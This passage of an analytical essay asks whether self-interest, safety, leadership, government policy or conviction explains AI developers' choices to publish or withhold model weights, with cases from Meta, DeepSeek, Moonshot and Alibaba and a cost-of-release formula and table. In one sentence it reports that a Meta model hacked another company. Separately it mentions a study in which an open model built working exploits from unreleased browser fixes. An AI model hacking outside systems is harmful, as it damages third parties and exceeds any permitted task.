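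A chip shortage can explain why Moonshot gave away a leading model, and perhaps why DeepSeek did, since neither could have served all the customers a closed model might have attracted. In Habibi's account, small firms with few products of their own should stay closed to earn money quickly, and firms that dominate the market for such products should gain little from work done by outsiders. The shortage helps explain why the prediction about small firms fits Mistral in early 2024 but not Moonshot or DeepSeek.

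Self-interest has more trouble explaining why Alibaba and Amazon made opposite choices. Both rent out computing from their own data centres, and both had customers who could use a stronger free model. Yet Amazon published Ergo two weeks after Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max. Alibaba may have had more revenue from paid access to lose, but outsiders don't know those figures. If self-interest could explain either choice, the choice each company made is little evidence that self-interest was the reason.

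### Meta's closure and its plans for paid access

Meta had no lead to protect when its managers first discussed a closed model in July 2025. By the time it launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it led open models. Epoch AI scores Muse Spark at 155.1, compared with 148.2 for Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January, and 157.7 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Twelve days after the launch, Kimi K2.6 cut Muse Spark's lead over open models to 3.5 points.

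That lead could have influenced the decision in April but not the discussion nine months earlier. An intention to make money from the next model fits both dates better, and Meta opened a paid API three months after the launch.

The evidence for this reading is indirect. No public document shows that Meta had decided on a paid API by July 2025, and when Muse Spark launched, Fortune (2026) described it as primarily an in-house tool. Meta may at first have wanted only to keep a good assistant out of competitors' apps, which would be a different commercial motive.

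### Safety thresholds

We could distinguish safety motives from self-interest if a developer withheld a model without a commercial reason to do so and cited a test it had set in advance. GPT-2 comes closest because OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2019, but OpenAI had only named a danger, without setting a test for it.

No later case is as clear. OpenAI's gpt-oss passed its threshold. Meta published its high-risk rating for Muse Spark after withholding the weights, and cited no test result for Muse Wonder. DeepSeek's new levels have not yet stopped a release, as far as outsiders know.

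Safety did affect what Moonshot released, because it deliberately made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, but it still published the weights.

Thresholds matter more as open-weight models get better at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* names Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model in cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The UK's AI Security Institute sees open models' lag behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare.

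The delay in hacking ability is longer than the four months Epoch AI found for general ability earlier in the year. This could mean that open developers are holding dangerous skills back, but they may just have put less work into those skills. Zhipu's licence gives little sign of caution. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it requires a security review only of companies above a $10 billion threshold, and few attackers are likely to work for companies of that size.

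### Changes of leadership

The cases give no evidence that changes in leadership explain the revisions. None shows a new leader altering a company's policy while its market position stayed the same. Zuckerberg, Li, Musk and Altman all helped lead their companies before and after the changes.

Wang joined Meta just before the first talk of a closed model, but his arrival cannot explain both of Meta's changes, because he still led its AI work when it published Muse Spark Open.

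Leaders may matter more where policy stayed the same. Another chief executive might have closed DeepSeek's R1, but nobody can observe DeepSeek without Liang.

### Government policy

Moonshot and Alibaba operate under the same government, but in November 2026 Moonshot published its best model and Alibaba withheld its own. If government policy were decisive, companies would change course together, including those with commercial reasons not to. Later that month, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, was still celebrating open release in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

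American policy may give developers a small reason to publish their weights. The White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Meta announced its return to open weights soon after the White House completed the framework, but sources had already described the plan to reporters in April.

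Mistral restricted commercial hosting of Large 4 even though it may lose the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models as a result. It apparently valued its hosting business more than the exemption.

Governments can also influence releases by changing what is profitable. American export controls, for example, make outside hosts more valuable to Moonshot. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a scale on which a developer may choose a point below the legal standard for open source. The licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open are partially open in this way.

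Public support for AI can make developers less open. Xu and colleagues consider a small subsidy for businesses that build products on a model. Under some conditions, the developer responds by restricting openness and raising its fee by more than the subsidy. Without the subsidy, the developer keeps its fee low so that customers gain experience and stay, but the subsidy makes a high fee more profitable.

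### Learning from events

If a developer changed its policy after new evidence and against its own business interests, that would be a good sign that it had honestly learned something. Baidu's Robin Li comes closest to this, because R1 disproved his public prediction about open models, but his new policy also suited Baidu. Baidu then kept Ernie 5.0 closed, although nothing had refuted what he said he had learned about adoption.

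The timing somewhat supports learning as an explanation. On Raschka's measure, R1 was further behind closed models than Llama 3.1 had been. If Baidu and OpenAI had responded only to how close free models were to the frontier, they would have had more reason to act in July 2024, when Li called open models an "IQ tax", than after R1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) even claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

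That is surely an exaggeration, but R1 may well have taken few sales from anyone in its first weeks. If so, Li and Altman were reacting to what they expected free models to do next. R1's low price, reasoning ability and permissive licence gave them good reason to revise those expectations, but they learned mostly about where their companies' interests lay.

Zuckerberg's 2026 essay is weaker evidence of learning. He cited Hugging Face's use of open models after the July break-in as support for openness. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that one of Meta's models had hacked another company days before the essay appeared. That event could just as easily have made him more cautious.

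### The search for costly openness

The best candidate for costly openness is still DeepInfer, the software that DeepSeek gave to competing hosts. DeepSeek's prices make its release of V4-Pro look less costly. *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (吕, 2026) reports that DeepSeek launched the finished model on 13 August 2026 and announced that evening that the peak price of output would rise from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. Mozilla counts this as the first list-price rise for an open model.

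DeepSeek would hardly have raised its price so much if it had expected free weights to take most of its customers. It must have thought that few hosts could match its service cheaply, so the share of revenue at risk (*p*) was small. Two months later it published DeepInfer, software that would help hosts do so. DeepInfer therefore put more of DeepSeek's income at risk than the weights had, and at higher prices. Outsiders still can't quantify how much Liang values openness.

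Kimi K3.1 Pro is a weaker candidate for a release that went against its developer's interest. It was 64 days behind the closed frontier, closer than any other release for which Raschka gives a figure, so Moonshot gave away something valuable. But Moonshot needed other companies' chips, and the K3 licence shows that it wanted hosts to pay. None of the releases by OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Alibaba or Amazon was clearly against its developer's interest.

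### What a withheld model implies

By the release rule, a decision to withhold weights puts a ceiling on how much a developer values openness:

**v ≤ p·r + k − a − c**

Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If publishing its best model would lose Anthropic a tenth of that, the company could value openness at several billion dollars a year and still keep the model closed. If a developer would lose little revenue by publishing a model and still keeps it closed, that is better evidence of how much it values openness.

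| Withheld model | Likely cost of release | What follows about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, the newest Claude models, Muse Wonder | Very high | Almost nothing |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Little existing income, but a possible API business | Meta valued openness less than that chance, unless safety decided the matter |
| Qwen4-Max | Moderate, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was free | Alibaba probably places only a modest value on openness |
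| Grok 3, GPT-3.5, the oldest Claude models | Probably low | The developer places little value on openness, unless the old design is still sensitive or it sees other harm in a release |

The last row counts most against Musk, who promised to release Grok 3 and demanded openness from a competitor, and less against Anthropic, which never promised open weights. Amodei says he believes in caution about dangerous models, so he could place little value on openness and still be sincere.

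### Interest and conviction together

Meta's choices in October 2026 are the best evidence for self-interest, because the same executives published one model and withheld another in the same week. Their beliefs about openness are very unlikely to have changed in that time. Safety could also explain the split, but self-interest also explains why Mistral closed its flagship and reopened it, and why OpenAI released a model for free after other free models had overtaken it.

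The best argument that conviction explains open releases is that people choose what kind of business to build. Liang took money from a hedge fund and sold access at a small margin, so DeepSeek gave up little profit by publishing its models. Ai2 found donors who would pay for openness. Someone who cares about open release will try to avoid a business that depends on secrecy, and the releases will then look self-interested. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* allows for this with its concept of "strategic market openness", where openness serves a firm's goals, which need not be commercial.

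This argument is persuasive for Ai2 and for DeepSeek's early years. It is much less persuasive for OpenAI and Meta, whose leaders chose to start selling access to closed models. Self-interest therefore better explains why some developers changed than why others stayed open.

Even one person can have mixed motives. Lambert, who helped build Ai2's models, told Harvard students that he did so for science and because sharing the benefits of AI felt right. He also said that open models had offered "a differentiated career path". Even he would struggle to say how much each reason contributed, and outsiders know far less about Zuckerberg's or Liang's reasons than he knows about his own.

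### Limits of the evidence

Most of these companies were chosen because they changed their policies, so the sample makes release policies look less stable than they are. Google has attracted less attention because it has consistently given away Gemma and sold Gemini. The cases also influenced one another, so the rows in the table are not all independent tests of whether self-interest explains the changes. R1 contributed to policy changes at both Baidu and OpenAI, and Kimi K3 contributed to Alibaba's.

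Saying that a company values openness is also a simplification. Altman said in 2025 that his colleagues disagreed about it. If a researcher cares a great deal about openness and a finance chief doesn't, a release may show only which of them won the argument. A later change in policy may reflect a shift in power inside the company, even if nobody's opinion changed.

Most of the reasons in the table come from announcements that companies wrote after making their decisions. For OpenAI, a lawsuit also revealed private emails in which executives discussed weakening their competitors. Few comparable records are public for the other developers, so OpenAI may look more calculating than Meta, Mistral or Moonshot only because outsiders can read its emails.
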